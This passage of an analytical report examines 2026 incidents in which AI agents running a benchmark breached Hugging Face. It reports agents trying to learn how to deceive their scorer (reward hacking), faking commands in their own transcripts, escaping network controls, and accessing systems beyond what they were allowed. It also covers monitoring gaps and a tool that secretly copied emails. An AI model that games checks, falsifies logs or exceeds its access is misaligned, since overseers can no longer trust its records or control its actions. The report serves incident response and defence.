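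Finally, the messages helped explain the motive, although the two reports differ on it. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal the solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to generate the codes that served as proof of success. But they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a code obtained by cheating, so they looked for clues about how to deceive it. An investigator with only the call records would have seen the agents break into another company, apparently to get answers they already had.

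The agents were wrong about the scorer. As far as the researchers could tell, OpenAI had not implemented the check, and the codes would have been accepted. The messages are therefore good evidence of what the agents believed but much weaker evidence about the systems they discussed. Because they were written during the work, they are arguably better evidence of the agents' purpose than a summary written afterwards.

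The board's content also suggested a cause that OpenAI could fix. The benchmark had 898 tasks, and no model had ever solved 198 of them (22%). According to OpenAI, those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Some of them may be impossible, and Wijk and colleagues found that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks. Removing such tasks might reduce the problem without changing the agents' access.

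### Gaps and false entries in the transcripts

The researchers used the message board as a second source to estimate how complete their transcripts were. They took 100 random messages, looked for the action that had written each one, and concluded that the transcripts contained a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. This is close to the action coverage rate described earlier, measured on real data. If the count was 90 out of 100, the 95% Wilson interval is about 83% to 94%.

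Much of the missing activity seems to have disappeared when an agent's environment was reset, which erased recent entries from its transcript. Some transcripts also ended early, for reasons the researchers couldn't establish. The transcripts were the central record of one of the most closely studied agent incidents so far, but they didn't include times for individual actions. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct the times in the time available, so the researchers estimated them and checked the method against 20 exact times that OpenAI had retrieved.

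Other entries were false. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%, showed clear signs that an agent had made one command appear in the transcript while a different one ran. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". All the cases the researchers found were small and obvious, and the preparations were visible in the transcripts. Their automated search missed at least one case they already knew about, so the true share is probably higher. A more careful forgery might also leave little evidence.

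This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that no attempt it observed to manipulate tool-use records affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. OpenAI may mean a different log from the transcripts it gave the researchers, or it may not count harmless tests. Without an explanation, the concrete example deserves more weight than the general statement. A hash chain wouldn't have caught the substitution, but a second log writer like the one in the experiment by Dai and colleagues might have, if the agents couldn't reach it too.

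The message board may also have changed before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, since agents had gained administrator access to the repository by then. The researchers saw attempts to edit or delete messages but none that succeeded, and they consider it unlikely that the agents altered the board in any important way.

The researchers were independent, but OpenAI had kept all the records they read. It also set the period under review and could redact non-public information, although the researchers state that they noted any redaction important to their conclusions. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, found by searching for known signs of the intrusion. When the researchers pointed out the limits of that sample, OpenAI supplied a broader set of 1,196, and they substantially revised their report. Logs selected using known indicators are likely to show mostly what the sender already knew.

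### Reading more than people can read

Both investigations relied on language models because there were too many records to read by hand in the time available. Hugging Face used the models to build a timeline and list the stolen credentials, and reports that this took hours instead of days. The outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of model access.

Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked material that contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. OpenAI's researchers had a similar problem until the company gave them a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters. Before an incident, an organisation that expects to analyse attack logs with a model should find one that won't block them.

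A model's reading of the logs needs checking too. Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and found that it missed a large amount of data in one case, invented differences between datasets in another, and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. When one agent submitted a malicious change with an innocent description, the model's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The researchers saw no sign that the model was lying to them, but doubt they would have noticed if it had been.

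SANS describes the more than 17,000 events in the Hugging Face log as mixed with agents' monologues and with benchmark code that resembled malware. A model or person searching the log for suspicious text could easily spend time on material that had had no effect.

### Changes to access and monitoring

After the discovery on 20 July, OpenAI went much further than its repair of 5 and 6 July, which had mostly blocked known routes. It stopped ExploitGym from running, initially denied the research workloads all outbound network access, and removed their access to Artifactory. For the longer term, it is limiting research systems to a short list of approved destinations. This is a better fit for agents that can find routes nobody has thought of, because it blocks every destination that isn't on the list.

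Hugging Face closed the flaws that had let the attackers in, replaced credentials and tightened the rules on what its clusters would run. According to noze, Hugging Face also blocked programs on those clusters from reaching a cloud service that supplies credentials.

OpenAI is also expanding automated monitoring of its agents' reasoning and actions, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. If responders can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. This rule addresses the failure of 27 June by making a pause the default when responders are unsure.

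OpenAI claims that the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly. But OpenAI is judging its own system knowing what to look for, and it gives no false alarm rate. That rate matters because a monitor that paged staff about every ambitious agent would also have caught this attack, but staff would soon have learned to ignore it. The June alert also suggests that an earlier page might have led to nothing.

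### Delays at OpenAI and Anthropic

Two other incidents of 2026 involved longer delays. In August, OpenAI learned that its agents had accessed a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, on 18 June, at least 44 days earlier. On 30 July, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed breaches involving its models that dated back to April. The disclosure came at least 91 days after the earliest breach, though the company may have found it sooner.

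How the company discovered the access, rather than the dates, can show whether the records were missing or unread. If staff found it by searching logs from the day it happened, the record existed but nobody had read it. If the first sign came from the affected organisation, the record may have been unread or missing, and someone would have to search the old logs to find out.

The remedy also depends on whether the record was unread or missing. A company with an unread record could start by running its current detectors over old transcripts, while one with a missing record would first have to find the route that its logging didn't cover. Retention periods matter too, because under a 14-day limit like Boomi's default, an unread record of 18 June would have been deleted by early July.

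### A file access without an audit entry

According to a 2025 report, Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can answer questions about an organisation's documents, could read a file without creating the expected entry in the audit log. If so, even a careful review of the log would not have revealed the access, because there was no record of it.

Suppose an administrator checks the log to find out who has seen a salary file. It contains entries for three payroll staff, but a fourth employee has asked Copilot to summarise the file. If Copilot's access left no entry, the administrator would conclude that only three people had seen the file's contents. Nothing in the log would look wrong, since an ordinary week might contain the same three entries.

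An administrator can use a harmless test file to look for such a gap, just as they can use test emails to find unlogged routes. The test is worth repeating after the vendor changes the product, because the change could open a new gap.

### An email tool that worked

The package postmark-mcp gave agents a tool for sending email. In 2025, security researchers reported that it also copied outgoing messages to a third party, while the calls appeared normal. It is a real example of the dishonest email server imagined at the beginning.

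If an organisation's agents try to send 2,000 emails through such a tool in a month and ten calls fail, the error rate is 0.5%, whether the tool copies none of the other 1,990 emails or all of them. An administrator who ranked tools by reliability would put this one near the top.

The call record would not show the extra recipient, because the tool added it after the gateway had forwarded the call. Detectors that score arguments and responses would find little sign of the addition, since both are genuine.

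Other records might have revealed the copying. If the copies went out through the same mail service, its delivery log would probably list the additional address. If the tool sent them directly, a network log might show an unfamiliar destination. A reviewer could also compare the package's code with the approved version. In this case the remedy is to remove the tool, even if it has performed well, and treat every email it handled as disclosed.

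### Comparing the cases

In the best-documented case, the main problem was reading and acting on records. That may not be typical, because incidents that leave records are more likely to be discovered. The attack on Hugging Face was discovered partly because the company had a security team and its own logs. A similar attack on a small company with neither might never have been noticed, and the number of undetected incidents is unknown.

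Case reports also can't show how often logs have prevented harm. If a reviewer spots a risky permission and removes it, there is usually no incident to report. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet. This became public only because the agent then found another way out.

| Case | Time to discovery | Record that mattered | Missing or unread? |
|---|---|---|---|
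| Hugging Face attack, at OpenAI | 9 days from the first breach; 23 days from the alert of 27 June | Transcripts and security alerts | Transcripts unread; earlier alerts read, but the response fell short |
| Hugging Face attack, at Hugging Face | Less than 58 hours from the first breach | Security signals and network logs | Signals recorded but not combined in time; the attacker's identity was missing |
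| Medicare portal | At least 44 days | OpenAI's logs or the portal's | The dates fit either |
| Anthropic's disclosure | At most about four months | Anthropic's logs or those of the affected organisations | The dates fit either |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Depends on when the gap began | The audit entry for the file | Missing, according to the report |
| postmark-mcp | Depends on when the copying began | The mail service's delivery log, network logs or the package's code | Missing from the call log; possibly unread elsewhere |
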